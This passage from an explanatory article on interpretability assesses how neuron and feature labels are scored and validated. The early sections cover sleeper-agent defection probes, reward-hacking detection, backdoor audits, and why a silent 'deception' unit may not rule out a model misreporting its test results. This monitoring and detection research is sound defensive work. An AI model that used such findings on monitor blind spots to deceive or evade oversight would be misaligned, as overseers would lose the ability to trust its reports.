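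The same words also appear in quite different situations. Anthropic reports that "fake" appears when Claude reads search results containing a prompt injection (hidden text meant to manipulate a model), and that "fictional" appears when Claude plays a character other than itself. A monitor that treated either word as a sign of evaluation awareness would raise false alarms on prompt injections and roleplay, even though the word fairly describes each case.

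In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues found a closer link between the words and behaviour. They trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour then improved in the same situations without the interruption, and "ethical", "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its J-lens lists. Ablating those representations largely undid the improvement. This is a best case, because the training itself linked the words to the behaviour. If a model learned to deceive during ordinary training, that training may never have linked the behaviour to the word "deception".

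These findings are consistent with Donnelly and colleagues' result. The audits show that the right words can appear and can matter in particular cases. The experiment with the § sign tested whether the words separate all the cases from all the non-cases, as a monitor must. Full-sentence readouts can also be right in particular cases. During their audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases in which the descriptions showed an unstated belief that the conversation was an evaluation, and they confirmed their findings with independent methods. The readouts are therefore useful to an investigator who follows up each lead, but confirming these cases doesn't show how many others the readouts missed.

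Labels work well when the thing to detect is in the text. The neurons that Shone and Dunlap selected by label detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually not as well as trained classifiers. Harmful content is in the text itself, so a label based on the text that activates a neuron suits this task. The result is good evidence that neurons can serve as content filters, but weaker evidence about whether a neuron labelled "deception" would fire while a model calmly misreports its test results.

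Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to look for hidden behaviour, by comparing each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. They tested models with backdoors (bad behaviour that a particular trigger sets off) and models that had picked up wider problems from narrow or seemingly unrelated training data. The neurons helped an auditor find what the training had added. This method selects neurons by the difference between the two models, and the label only has to help a person interpret them, so a rough label is much less dangerous than it would be in an alarm.

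Linear probes can track behaviour without relying on any labelled unit. Anthropic built "defection probes" for sleeper agents, which are models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. It made the probes from generic pairs, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered "yes" and "no", without using any information about the trigger or the dangerous behaviour. The probes predicted when the models would misbehave, with AUROC scores above 0.99. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating), and probes that detect it.

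A model's activations can carry a strong signal about what it is doing, and a direction made from a few plain words can sometimes detect that signal. But Donnelly and colleagues' four probes built from contrasting prompts, such as evaluation versus real use, had median AUCs of only 0.45 to 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. One possible explanation for the difference is that a sleeper agent switches between two sharply different modes, while the Qwen model responds to many small cues. In either case, nobody could have predicted from the wording of the prompts which probes would work.

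### What a silent "deception" unit shows

Suppose a model deceives its user in one run out of ten, and a researcher has two units labelled "deception". Unit A activates when the model deceives, though it misses many cases. Unit B activates on text about deception, which is only slightly more common when the model is deceiving.

| | Fires in deceptive runs | Fires in honest runs | Chance of deception if it fires | Chance of deception if it is silent |
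|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 60% | 5% | 57% | 4.5% |
| Unit B | 6% | 5% | 12% | 9.9% |

Units A and B have the same label and could have very similar top examples. But the chance of deception falls by more than half when unit A is inactive and barely changes when unit B is inactive, because unit B's inactivity tells the researcher only that the text probably didn't discuss deception.

To tell whether a unit labelled "deception" tracks deception, researchers need to know how often it fires when the model is deceiving, and they can measure that only on runs they know to be deceptive. The result may not carry over to other kinds of run. Donnelly and colleagues' best token score had an AUC of 0.821 on ordinary conversations but 0.516 on the Triggers set, so anyone who had checked it only on the conversations would have trusted low scores far too much on the Triggers set. The problem could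 well be worse for deception, because the cases a unit misses may be those in which the model's words reveal the least.

A single inactive unit also doesn't show what the rest of the model is doing. On EvalAwareBench, QwQ-32B still made some statements about tests when 1,000 of its neurons were held fixed, and the neurons that mattered included some whose top tokens had no obvious connection to tests. If a model's handling of deception is spread out in the same way, the unit with the clearest label could stay at zero while hundreds of others, with labels nobody would think to check, carry the information.

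## How can a wrong label score well?

Few researchers have time to check by hand how often each unit fires when its label applies, so they usually have a language model both write and grade the labels. Most grades come from one of two procedures, and a label that is far too broad can score well on both.

### Two common scores

In its 2023 project, OpenAI scored each neuron's label by the Pearson correlation between the neuron's real activations and the ones GPT-4 simulated from the label. The correlation is 1 when the two rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 when they have no linear relationship. According to *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, each score came from ten text excerpts, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random.

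Simulating every token takes a lot of compute, so many researchers now ask a judge model which texts activate the unit. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes the version in SAEBench, a benchmark for sparse autoencoders. The judge writes a description from some examples, then predicts whether the feature is active on texts it hasn't seen. The score is the share of correct predictions. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses a similar test with 20 texts per neuron, ten that activate it and ten that don't.

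Testing on equal numbers of active and silent texts keeps a label from scoring well just because the unit rarely fires. Suppose a unit fires on 10 texts out of 1,000, all 10 about cats. The label "never fires" is right about the other 990, so its accuracy on the whole collection is 99%. On ten active and ten silent texts, its accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing.

But balancing the test makes broad labels look better than they are. In the table, 5 of the cat texts are about Persians, 10 more texts are about other pets, and 80 more are about other animals.

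| Label | Texts it covers | Accuracy on all 1,000 | Average accuracy on ten active and ten silent texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cats" | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| "Persian cats" | 5 | 99.5% | 75% |
| "pets" | 20 | 99% | 99.5% |
| "animals" | 100 | 91% | 95.5% |
| "never fires" | 0 | 99% | 50% |

The label "animals" scores 95.5% on the balanced test, although the unit is inactive on nine out of ten texts about animals. Only 90 of the 990 texts where the unit is inactive mention an animal, so a random sample of ten of them will contain about one that counts against the label.

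The simulation score has the same weakness. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* gives the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the label "years 2000 and 2001". If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that it appears in any of the five random excerpts is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. The label will therefore almost always get a perfect score, even though "2001" never activates the neuron.

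In its list of contributions, OpenAI credits Leo Gao with first noticing that the explanations were too broad. OpenAI also found that it could raise scores by asking GPT-4 for possible counterexamples and revising each explanation based on how the neuron responded to them.

### How accurate were the best-scoring labels?

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested 300 of the labels that had scored at least 0.8. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put each one in a sentence. The researchers then checked whether the neuron fired. They also searched a large corpus for text that made the neuron fire and checked whether the label covered it.

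On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the cases their labels described (precision), and the labels covered 50% of the cases in which the neurons fired (recall). One neuron labeled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence.

The recall figure counts any activation above zero, so it may be low partly because of weak firings that have little effect. Weak firings can't explain low precision, because even the slightest positive activation counted in the label's favour.

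The labels did contain real information, since their average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.56 and fell to zero when the researchers paired them with random neurons. But among the 300 labels, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation score, so a label that scored 0.95 was no more likely to be accurate than one that scored 0.8. All 300 had high simulation scores, so the score may still separate good labels from terrible ones.

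### Damaging a correct label on purpose

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) puts 19 earlier evaluation methods into one framework. Each method computes a score from two lists with one entry per input. One list records how strongly the unit activated, and the other records whether the label applies.

The methods differ in the function, the source of the judgements about whether the label applies, the size of each input (such as a token or a whole text), and the dataset. Oikarinen and colleagues say that the dataset should not overlap with the one used to write the label.

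Some methods for scoring labels measure less than they seem to. In a common test, people see a neuron's top activating examples and judge whether the label fits. This measures only recall, because nobody checks texts that fit the label but don't activate the neuron.

Let *B* be the number of texts on which the unit fires and the label applies, *F* the number on which the unit fires, and *L* the number to which the label applies. Then

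recall = *B* / *F*

precision = *B* / *L*

F1 = 2*B* / (*F* + *L*)

IoU = *B* / (*F* + *L* − *B*)

IoU stands for intersection over union. It always ranks labels in the same order as F1. For the cat unit, the scores on all 1,000 texts are:

| Label | Recall | Precision | F1 | IoU | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cats" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Persian cats" | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
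| "pets" | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| "animals" | 1 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.1 | 0.30 |

Recall is perfect for "cats", "pets" and "animals", because all three labels cover every text on which the unit fires. Precision is perfect for both "cats" and "Persian cats", because the unit fires on everything that either label covers. The other three measures fall whether a label is too broad or too narrow.

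Oikarinen and colleagues devised two sanity checks for the metrics that score labels. Both start with a correct label for a neuron, represented as a list of the inputs the label applies to. The *missing labels test* removes about half of those inputs at random, which makes the label too narrow. The *extra labels test* adds random inputs until the list is about twice as long, which makes the label too broad. Either change makes the label worse, so a sound metric should give it a lower score.

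The tests covered real units from vision and language models and simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly. For a metric to pass, its score had to fall by more than a thousandth of its range for over 90% of the neurons in every version of the tests. Only five of the 18 metrics passed. The table gives results for real units.

| Metric | Score fell after labels were removed | Score fell after labels were added | Passed overall |
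|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Yes |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | Yes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Yes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Yes |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | No |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | No |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | No |
| Correlation, half the sample from top activations | 87.8% | 60.3% | No |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | No |
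| Difference in mean activation | 59.8% | 99.3% | No |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | No |

AUPRC is the area under a curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold for applying the label changes. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on active and silent inputs. A judge's score on ten active and ten silent texts estimates balanced accuracy, so the judge test is known to be poor at detecting labels that are too broad.

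Most of the failures come from rare concepts. If a label is exactly right and the unit fires on a fraction *f* of inputs, widening the label to cover twice as many inputs lowers balanced accuracy by *f* / (2(1 − *f*)). That is a noticeable 0.056 for a unit that fires on 10% of inputs but only 0.0005 for one that fires on 0.1%, and autoencoder features are often rarer than that.

A label's score depends on the sampling as much as on the formula. Correlation passed Oikarinen and colleagues' tests on representative data, but failed when they took half the sample from the strongest activations, as OpenAI's project had done. Sampling this way makes correlation behave more like recall, which they think explains why labels with high simulation scores had modest F1 scores.

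Real labels don't go wrong at random, but Oikarinen and colleagues got essentially the same results when they repeated the extra labels test with real broader categories instead of random additions. They describe passing as necessary but not sufficient. Cosine similarity passes, for example, but adding a constant to all of a neuron's activations changes the score, which makes it a risky choice for neurons that are always somewhat active.

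They mainly recommend using one of the five metrics that passed and not relying on any of the others alone. They also warn about tests that use generated text. For instance, if a neuron fired on all cats, the label "Persian cats" would be too narrow but would easily pass Gur-Arieh and colleagues' input test.

Following the guideline can take a lot of work. If a feature fires once in 100,000 tokens, a random sample of a million tokens contains about ten firings, and the judge has to consider all the other tokens too. To reduce the work, Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring recall on real text that activates the unit, measuring precision on text generated to fit the label, and combining the two into F1. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* did this for the GPT-2 labels.

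### High scores from untrained networks

Even an accurate label may describe something the model didn't learn in training. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia language models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) and on copies with random weights, which can't do anything useful with language.

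Llama 3.1 70B wrote labels for 100 features from each autoencoder. The labels were then scored with a test called fuzzing, in which special characters marked some tokens in each text and Llama used the label to judge whether those tokens were the ones that activated the feature. In many settings, labels for the random networks scored about as well as labels for the trained ones, and in the largest model the results overlapped.

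The test can give low scores. Heap and colleagues included a control in which every token got a new random vector each time it appeared, and labels for this control scored close to chance. Among the smallest models, the random networks also scored lower than the trained ones, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores could distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one.

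The scores are probably high because even a random network tends to produce similar activations each time it processes the same word. "Papers" always enters as the same vector and passes through the same weights. An autoencoder can learn a feature for the resulting activations, and "the word 'papers'" is then an easy and correct label.

Heap and colleagues therefore also used entropy to measure how many different tokens activate a feature. A feature that activates on only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, and some features had both high entropy and high label scores. In the random networks, features that responded to more tokens tended to have worse scores. So the trained models did have more abstract features with good labels, but this wasn't visible in the average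 score.

The labels for random networks weren't always right, either. One feature's top examples were the "Stark" in Starkville, in Tony Stark and in a lighting company called Stark Raving Solutions. The labelling model described the feature as responding to nouns for people or entities with possessions or authority.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder. Their partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

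These baselines were only partly random. One version fixed the features' output vectors but let training choose when each feature fired, which is all that a label score depends on. The version with nearly fixed directions kept each vector's cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or higher, so training could still determine up to 36% of the vector's squared length. A good score is more surprising in the third version, which fixed the input weights and let training adjust only the firing thresholds and the output vectors.

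### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond. The scan had produced so many measurements that some would look significant by chance, and the analysis hadn't corrected for this.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability methods can produce false positives. In its demonstration, a BERT model with random weights processed 300 sentences from film reviews. Several of the model's internal measurements still correlated with whether a review was positive, at the usual 5% significance level. A researcher who tested all 442,368 neurons in Qwen3-8B for a concept at that level would expect about 22,000 apparent hits even if none of the neurons represented it.

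Standard corrections for multiple comparisons deal with this. But an effect can be much too large to be chance and still be no larger in the real model than in a random one. For those cases, the paper proposes running the entire analysis again on *B* randomised networks and computing

*p* = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as high) / (*B* + 1)

If 3 out of 100 randomised networks match the real one, *p* is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 randomised networks, the real one has to beat all of them for *p* to be below 0.05.

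The paper also applied this test to linear probes. Probes for sentiment did much better than guessing in every layer of the trained BERT, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on 100 random versions in any layer. Probes for parts of speech beat those on the random versions only in the middle layers. In Pythia-160M, probes for the location of places beat those on versions with random layers by the end of the network.

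The equivalent test for labels would be to train autoencoders on randomised networks, label the features and compare the average scores. Judging by Heap and colleagues' results, many respectable averages would fail. The individual labels could still be true, because the test measures how much the trained network adds. The paper makes a similar point about parts of speech, since much of that information is already in the token vectors and survives a pass through random layers.

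Several incompatible explanations may fit the evidence equally well. The paper considers this the deeper problem, and comparing with random networks doesn't solve it. A perfect judge with ten active and ten silent texts would give "cats" and "pets" the same full marks about 90% of the time. The paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit and asking richer questions to separate them. In this case, a few texts about dogs would show which label is right. The paper exempts exploratory work from these demands, which seems sensible because a doubtful label can still suggest a good experiment.

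### When the reference label is wrong

Some researchers compare a new label with an existing one that they treat as correct. Mistakes in the existing label then count against the new one.

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models to describe autoencoder features in Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4.1 mini compared each description with Neuronpedia's label for the same feature and rated the match from 0 to 1. The team then examined 100 descriptions that scored 0.

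| Main reason for the zero | Share |
|---|---|
| The reference label was wrong, noisy or ambiguous | 43.5% |
| The trained model's description was wrong | about 27% |
| The feature fired too rarely to characterise well | 18% |
| The judge missed a match | 11% |

One feature fires on phrases such as "rather than" and "not". Neuronpedia labeled it as being about technical and computational terms. The trained model correctly described it as being about comparisons and contrasts, but that description scored zero.

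The 43.5% is a share of the zeros, so it doesn't mean 43.5% of Neuronpedia's labels are bad. A reference label is more likely to be bad when the description conflicts with it than when the two agree. A wrong description can also score 1 if it repeats a mistake in the reference. The models learned from Neuronpedia labels, so they may have learned to repeat some of the same mistakes. Nobody examined the high scores for this.

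Li and colleagues also used a simulation score, which needs no reference label. Descriptions from the trained Llama-3.1-8B scored 45.1 out of 100 on it, slightly higher than the 43.3 for the Neuronpedia labels that had served as the reference. Oikarinen and colleagues advise against comparing descriptions with reference labels because a neuron that is polysemantic, or that responds to something without a name, may have no single correct description.

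### Can a weak score still rank labels?

One defence of these scores is that researchers mostly use them to compare labels or methods, and a biased score can still rank them correctly. Decent evidence supports this defence.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested metrics on neurons whose correct labels they knew, such as the output neurons of an image classifier. With each metric, they scored every neuron against every label in a set and measured how consistently the correct pairs scored highest, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing is close to 0. Correlation on representative data reached 0.88, F1 reached 0.81, recall 0.67, and correlation with half the sample drawn from top activations 0.66. The last two had failed the sanity checks but still ranked labels far better than chance.

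The ranking of methods can also stay the same when the test changes. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) scored its labels again using only random excerpts. The scores were much lower than when top activations were included, but the autoencoder features still consistently beat the baselines, especially in early layers.

Large differences are probably real too. In *Sparse Transformer*, neurons in a model designed for sparse activity scored 0.866 on the judge test, compared with 0.667 in an ordinary model of the same width and 0.565 in a smaller one. The sparse model's neurons presumably fire more rarely, which makes it easier for broad labels to pass the test, but that alone probably couldn't explain a gap of 0.2.

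The defence is much weaker for labels that are close in meaning. Someone improving a label usually has to choose between candidates like "cats" and "pets". The judge test seldom separates these, so a few mistakes by the judge can decide which one wins. Choosing the best of many candidates this way also favours broad labels, because the test lowers a narrow label's score whenever it misses an active text but rarely detects that a label is too broad.

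A score that ranks well is also a poor guide to how many labels are right. *Sparse Transformer*'s average of 0.866 could mean that 73% of the labels are perfect and the rest are no better than guesses, or that nearly all of them are somewhat wrong.

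## What tests should a label pass before researchers rely on it?

A high average score doesn't show which labels are right, so a researcher who wants to rely on one label has to test that label. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues proposed a two-part test. The neuron should fire on everything the label covers and on nothing else, and the model should use the neuron to carry the concept the label names.

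They wrote the requirement about firing as a condition on every input *q* in a test set:

*a*(*q*) > 0 if and only if *q* is in *S*

A label should cover the strings that activate the neuron and exclude those that don't. To test the label "years between 2000 and 2003", researchers might use those four years, "pizza" and "$5.75". The label fails if the neuron stays at zero on "2001" or fires on "pizza".

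On this test, OpenAI's best-scoring labels for GPT-2 XL had a precision of 64% and a recall of 50%. The team checked the test sentences by hand and found over 95% of them valid, so faulty sentences explain few of the errors.

Some labels are too vague to test. More than 30% of OpenAI's labels contain the phrase "related to", and it is unclear whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers pasta, or whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" covers question marks. Before testing a label, a researcher has to decide what it excludes. Huang and colleagues thought a formal language might work better than English, and *Semantic Regexes* (2025) describes a later attempt to write labels in a structured language.

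Other checks come from different papers. The table orders them so that a researcher can correct a label with easier tests before running the harder ones.

| Test | An early use | Error it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Several datasets | Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2021 | The pattern exists in only one collection of text |
| Samples from the whole activation range | Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | The label fits only the strongest firings |
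| Near misses | OpenAI, 2023 | The label is too broad |
| Precision and recall together | Huang and colleagues, 2023 | The label is too broad or too narrow |
| Newly written inputs | Huang and colleagues, 2023 | The label describes the texts found, but not what they had in common |
| Random baselines | Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2021 | Almost any unit would have scored as well |
| Interventions | Huang and colleagues, 2023 | The neuron fires on the concept but the model doesn't use it that way |

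All seven tests can be applied to the hypothetical lyrics neuron. It fires on 2,000 tokens in song lyrics, with activations from 1 to 11, and on 8,000 tokens in other text, with activations from 0 to 2. Its label, "song lyrics", comes from its 20 strongest examples.

### Reading more of what the neuron fires on

Suppose a researcher searches a Spanish corpus that includes plenty of songs, and the neuron's activation never goes above 1.4, compared with 11 in the original corpus. The label should now be "English song lyrics". As the BERT study showed, the ten Spanish texts with the highest activations might on their own have suggested some other plausible label, so researchers need to compare the sizes of the activations as well as the texts.

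Next, the researcher divides the original range into 11 equal bands and reads 20 texts from each. The top nine bands contain only lyrics. The lowest band contains none, and the one above it contains about one in 20. The other texts in these two bands are poems, hymns and texts with no obvious connection to music. "English song lyrics" therefore holds only for activations above 2, and the label should include that limit.

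Researchers could instead write a separate label for each band. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for image networks that labels five bands separately. The method did rather poorly in the paper's automated comparison, probably because its fixed list of concepts lacked things like animal species.

Gated neurons need more careful sampling. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, a tool for examining such neurons, point out that the gate *g* and the other input *u* can each be positive or negative. The four combinations have quite different functions in some neurons. The activation is positive both when the two inputs are positive and when they are negative, so sorting by activation mixes these cases. If the lyrics neuron is gated, some of its 8,000 weak firings could come from negative inputs and be unrelated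 to what makes it fire on songs. The researcher can check this by sampling each combination separately.

Near misses are texts that resemble the labelled concept but fall outside it. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature labelled "belt" that responds to the expression "under someone's belt". A sentence about a leather belt would expose the mistake, but a random sample of text might not include one.

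For the lyrics neuron, the obvious near misses are rhyming poems, concert reviews and lists of song titles. If none of them pushes the activation above 2, the researcher should then compare different kinds of lyrics. Suppose the neuron fires strongly on choruses and hardly at all on verses. The top 20 examples were all choruses, but nobody had a reason to notice because a chorus is also a lyric. The researcher would then narrow the label to "repeated lines in English songs".

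### Counting both kinds of error

A few examples can suggest a better label, but they don't show how much better it is. Suppose the corpus contains 6,500 tokens of lyrics. Of these, 5,000 are in English, and 2,000 of those English tokens are in repeated lines. The researcher counts the neuron as firing only when its activation is above 2, which happens on 1,800 tokens.

| Label | Tokens it covers | Covered tokens on which the neuron fires | Precision | Recall | F1 |
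|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "song lyrics" | 6,500 | 1,800 | 28% | 100% | 0.43 |
| "English song lyrics" | 5,000 | 1,800 | 36% | 100% | 0.53 |
| "repeated lines in English songs" | 2,000 | 1,700 | 85% | 94% | 0.89 |
| "repeated lines in English love songs" | 400 | 380 | 95% | 21% | 0.35 |

Recall alone would have favoured the original label, and precision alone would have favoured the love songs.

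Some papers swap the meanings of "precision" and "recall". Puri and colleagues treat the neuron as a detector of the concept, so their "precision" is the share of firings that the label covers, which is recall in the table. Their measure of *purity* averages this share over every possible threshold, weighting each threshold by how many more labelled texts it lets in, so researchers don't have to choose a cut-off such as 2. But computed over the lyrics neuron's 10,000 firings, the purity of "song lyrics" is about 0.95, although only a fifth of the firings are in lyrics, because the strong firings dominate the average. The choice of texts matters too, because this calculation leaves out all the verses on which the neuron doesn't fire.

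Huang and colleagues found that high simulation scores don't pick out accurate labels, and this seems to hold for a newer model. Puri and colleagues tested Transluce's descriptions of 1,000 random neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The 10% of descriptions with the best simulation scores did only marginally better than average on two of FADE's measures, and had worse purity.

### Making human ratings affordable

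To compute precision, researchers need to know which texts the label covers. People are the natural choice to judge this, but they are expensive. Oikarinen and colleagues estimated that having three people check every image in their dataset would cost about $600 for one neuron and one label. Earlier studies avoided this cost by showing people only the most strongly activating images, so they measured only recall.

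They wanted the correlation between activation and label over the whole dataset. That correlation is an average with one term per image:

ρ = average of *ā*(*x*) × *c̄*(*x*)

where *ā*(*x*) is the neuron's activation on image *x* and *c̄*(*x*) records whether the concept is present, both rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An average can usually be estimated from a small random sample. The trouble is that most concepts are rare. If 100 passages out of 100,000 are lyrics, a random sample of 90 has only a 9% chance of containing even one.

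Importance sampling solves this by choosing informative cases more often and giving them less weight. Oikarinen and colleagues used SigLIP, an image model that takes little compute to run, to predict which images contained the concept. They sampled each image with a probability *q*(*x*) roughly proportional to the size of *ā*(*x*) times SigLIP's rescaled prediction. To undo the bias, they multiplied each term by *p*/*q*(*x*), where *p* is the image's probability under uniform sampling.

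The same idea would work for lyrics. Suppose a classifier that needs little compute picks out 100 likely passages from the 100,000, and the researcher draws 45 passages from those and 45 from the rest. Each likely passage then has a weight of 0.002, and each of the others has a weight of about 2. If raters decide that 36 of the likely passages are lyrics and none of the others are, the estimated share is 36 × 0.002 / 90, or 0.08%. That is 80 passages in the whole collection, as expected if 80% of the 100 likely passages are lyrics.

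In tests on an image network, this method needed about one-thirtieth as many ratings as uniform sampling to reach the same accuracy. Sampling by activation alone, without SigLIP, also greatly reduced the number of ratings needed.

However, the heavy weights make raters' mistakes more serious. Oikarinen and colleagues measured a 13% error rate among Amazon Mechanical Turk workers. At that rate, raters would mark about 6 of the 45 ordinary passages as lyrics, which would raise the estimate from 80 passages to over 13,000. The team therefore used Bayes' rule to combine each rating with a starting probability. If that probability is 1%, one "yes" from a rater who is wrong 13% of the time raises it only to 6%, and a second "yes" raises it to 31%. With SigLIP's guess as the starting probability, this method cut the number of ratings needed by a further factor of about five.

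Together, the two savings cut the cost of the main study from an estimated $108,000 to $720. That paid for ratings of 1,000 neuron-label pairs, with two people looking at 90 images for each pair. The expected error was about 12%. Labels from Linear Explanations, which describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, came first in both networks, even though the study limited each label to one concept. The team thinks this is because it was the only method designed to fit the whole range of activations. It is a little worrying that SigLIP helped to both write and score those labels, but they still came first when the team gave every image the same starting probability.

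Even these labels had an average correlation of only about 0.19 with the neurons' activations. The study covered only late layers of two image networks, so the figure may not apply to language models.

### Writing new text

Ordinary text may not contain the case that would distinguish two labels. In an existing corpus, for example, a repeated song lyric nearly always has the same words and the same layout, so a researcher can't tell which of them the neuron responds to. Researchers can test this by writing new text that changes one and keeps the other the same.

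Suppose a language model writes 40 songs and then makes several versions of each. Removing the line breaks doesn't change the lyrics neuron's activation, but changing one word in the repeated line cuts it from 8 to 1. Researchers then need to narrow the label again, to "lines repeated word for word in English songs".

FADE has a measure called *clarity* for this kind of test. A language model writes texts from the description, and the researcher compares the neuron's activations on them with its activations on random natural text. If *P* is the chance that a written text gets a higher activation than a random one, then

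clarity = |2*P* − 1|

Clarity is 0 when *P* is 50% and 0.9 when *P* is 95%. It is also 0.9 when *P* is 5%, so a neuron that responds with strongly negative activations, like the "John" neuron, can still score well.

The original label, "song lyrics", would probably have high clarity, because most songs that a model writes from it would have a chorus, which would activate the neuron. High clarity shows that text written from the label tends to activate the neuron, but the label can still be much too broad. To detect this, researchers also need to write text that fits the label in unusual ways, such as a song with no chorus.

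*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026), a study of image networks, builds this step into labelling. Its method constructs inputs from a hypothesised concept and checks whether the neuron responds. The paper also warns that a neuron may have no well-defined function, in which case its top examples may show little more than its ordinary responses. Testing new inputs is a fairly good way to detect such a neuron, because no description will produce inputs that reliably activate it.

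### Comparing with random neurons

OpenAI's labels easily beat random pairings when Huang and colleagues tested one neuron at a time, but the result was less clear when they combined several neurons. For each label, they trained a linear probe on the activations of the neurons with the most similar labels and measured how well it predicted where the label applied. They then did the same with random neurons.

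| Neurons in the probe | F1 with neurons chosen by label | F1 with random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

The probe did nearly as well with any 16 neurons, because training can extract a common concept from almost any sizeable group. Without the last column, 0.73 would look like evidence that the labels identified the right 16.

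For the lyrics neuron, the researcher could compute F1 for "lines repeated word for word in English songs" on 100 random neurons from the same layer. If the best of them scores 0.2, the label is specific to this neuron. If ten of them score 0.8, the label may still be true, but it doesn't distinguish this neuron from the others. The researcher could also run the same analysis on a randomised network, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends, to test whether the result depends on training.

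### Changing the neuron

In the other half of their test, Huang and colleagues checked whether the model uses the neuron as the label implies. They needed a task that depends on the concept and that the model always gets right, such as completing "The year after 2023 is". They recorded a neuron's activation while the model read "The year after 2000 is", then set the neuron to that value while the model completed the 2023 prompt. If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001. If it still answers 2024, the neuron doesn't carry the year in a way that affects this task.

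One neuron is unlikely to do this alone, so the team swapped groups of neurons together. They chose four concepts (numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations) that cover 80,000 of OpenAI's labels, or 27%. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, changing the tense of a verb and naming a country's capital. For each concept, they ranked the neurons in three ways and swapped the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on, up to the whole layer.

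Neurons ranked by OpenAI's labels changed the answer about as often as random neurons did. Labels about numbers did better than random, but were still far behind the third ranking, which used no labels. That ranking chose the neurons whose activations best matched where the concept appeared in the test inputs. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons in that ranking accounted for 80% of the layer's effect.

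So some neurons did carry these concepts, but the labels didn't identify them. This counts against using the labels to edit GPT-2 XL. It doesn't show that a label such as "verbs" misdescribes when its neuron fires, and a neuron may detect numbers for some purpose other than converting miles. The team also found no task in which swapping one neuron changed the answer, and 20% of a layer in GPT-2 XL is still about 1,280 neurons.

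Shone and Dunlap had more success steering models with neurons they chose partly by description. They also read each neuron's output vector, whereas OpenAI's labels described only the texts that activate a neuron. This probably explains much of the difference in results, but the models and tasks also differed, so we can't say how much each change contributed.

FADE's intervention test is called *faithfulness*. The researcher sets the neuron to zero, then multiplies its activation by several factors, including negative ones, and has a judge count how many continuations express the concept each time. If *R*₀ is the share with the neuron at zero and *R* is the highest share at any factor, then

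faithfulness = (*R* − *R*₀) / (1 − *R*₀)

with a minimum of zero. If 10% of the continuations express the concept at zero and 40% do at the best factor, the score is 0.33. Taking the best of several factors will sometimes give a positive score by chance, so this measure also needs random neurons for comparison.

*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* points out that if switching off a neuron makes a model perform worse, this shows that the model relies on the neuron but not that the neuron's label is accurate.

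Suppose that amplifying the lyrics neuron makes the model repeat its previous line, in recipes as well as in lyrics, but doesn't make it write songs. Switching the neuron off makes the model slightly more likely to change a word when it returns to a chorus. The finished label is then "fires on lines repeated word for word in English songs, and promotes copying the earlier line". A researcher who relied on the label "song lyrics" and amplified the neuron to get a song would instead have got a recipe that repeated "stir the sauce".

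### Four tests on a current model

Tigges and colleagues put their descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B through four tests, which go well beyond a single simulation score.

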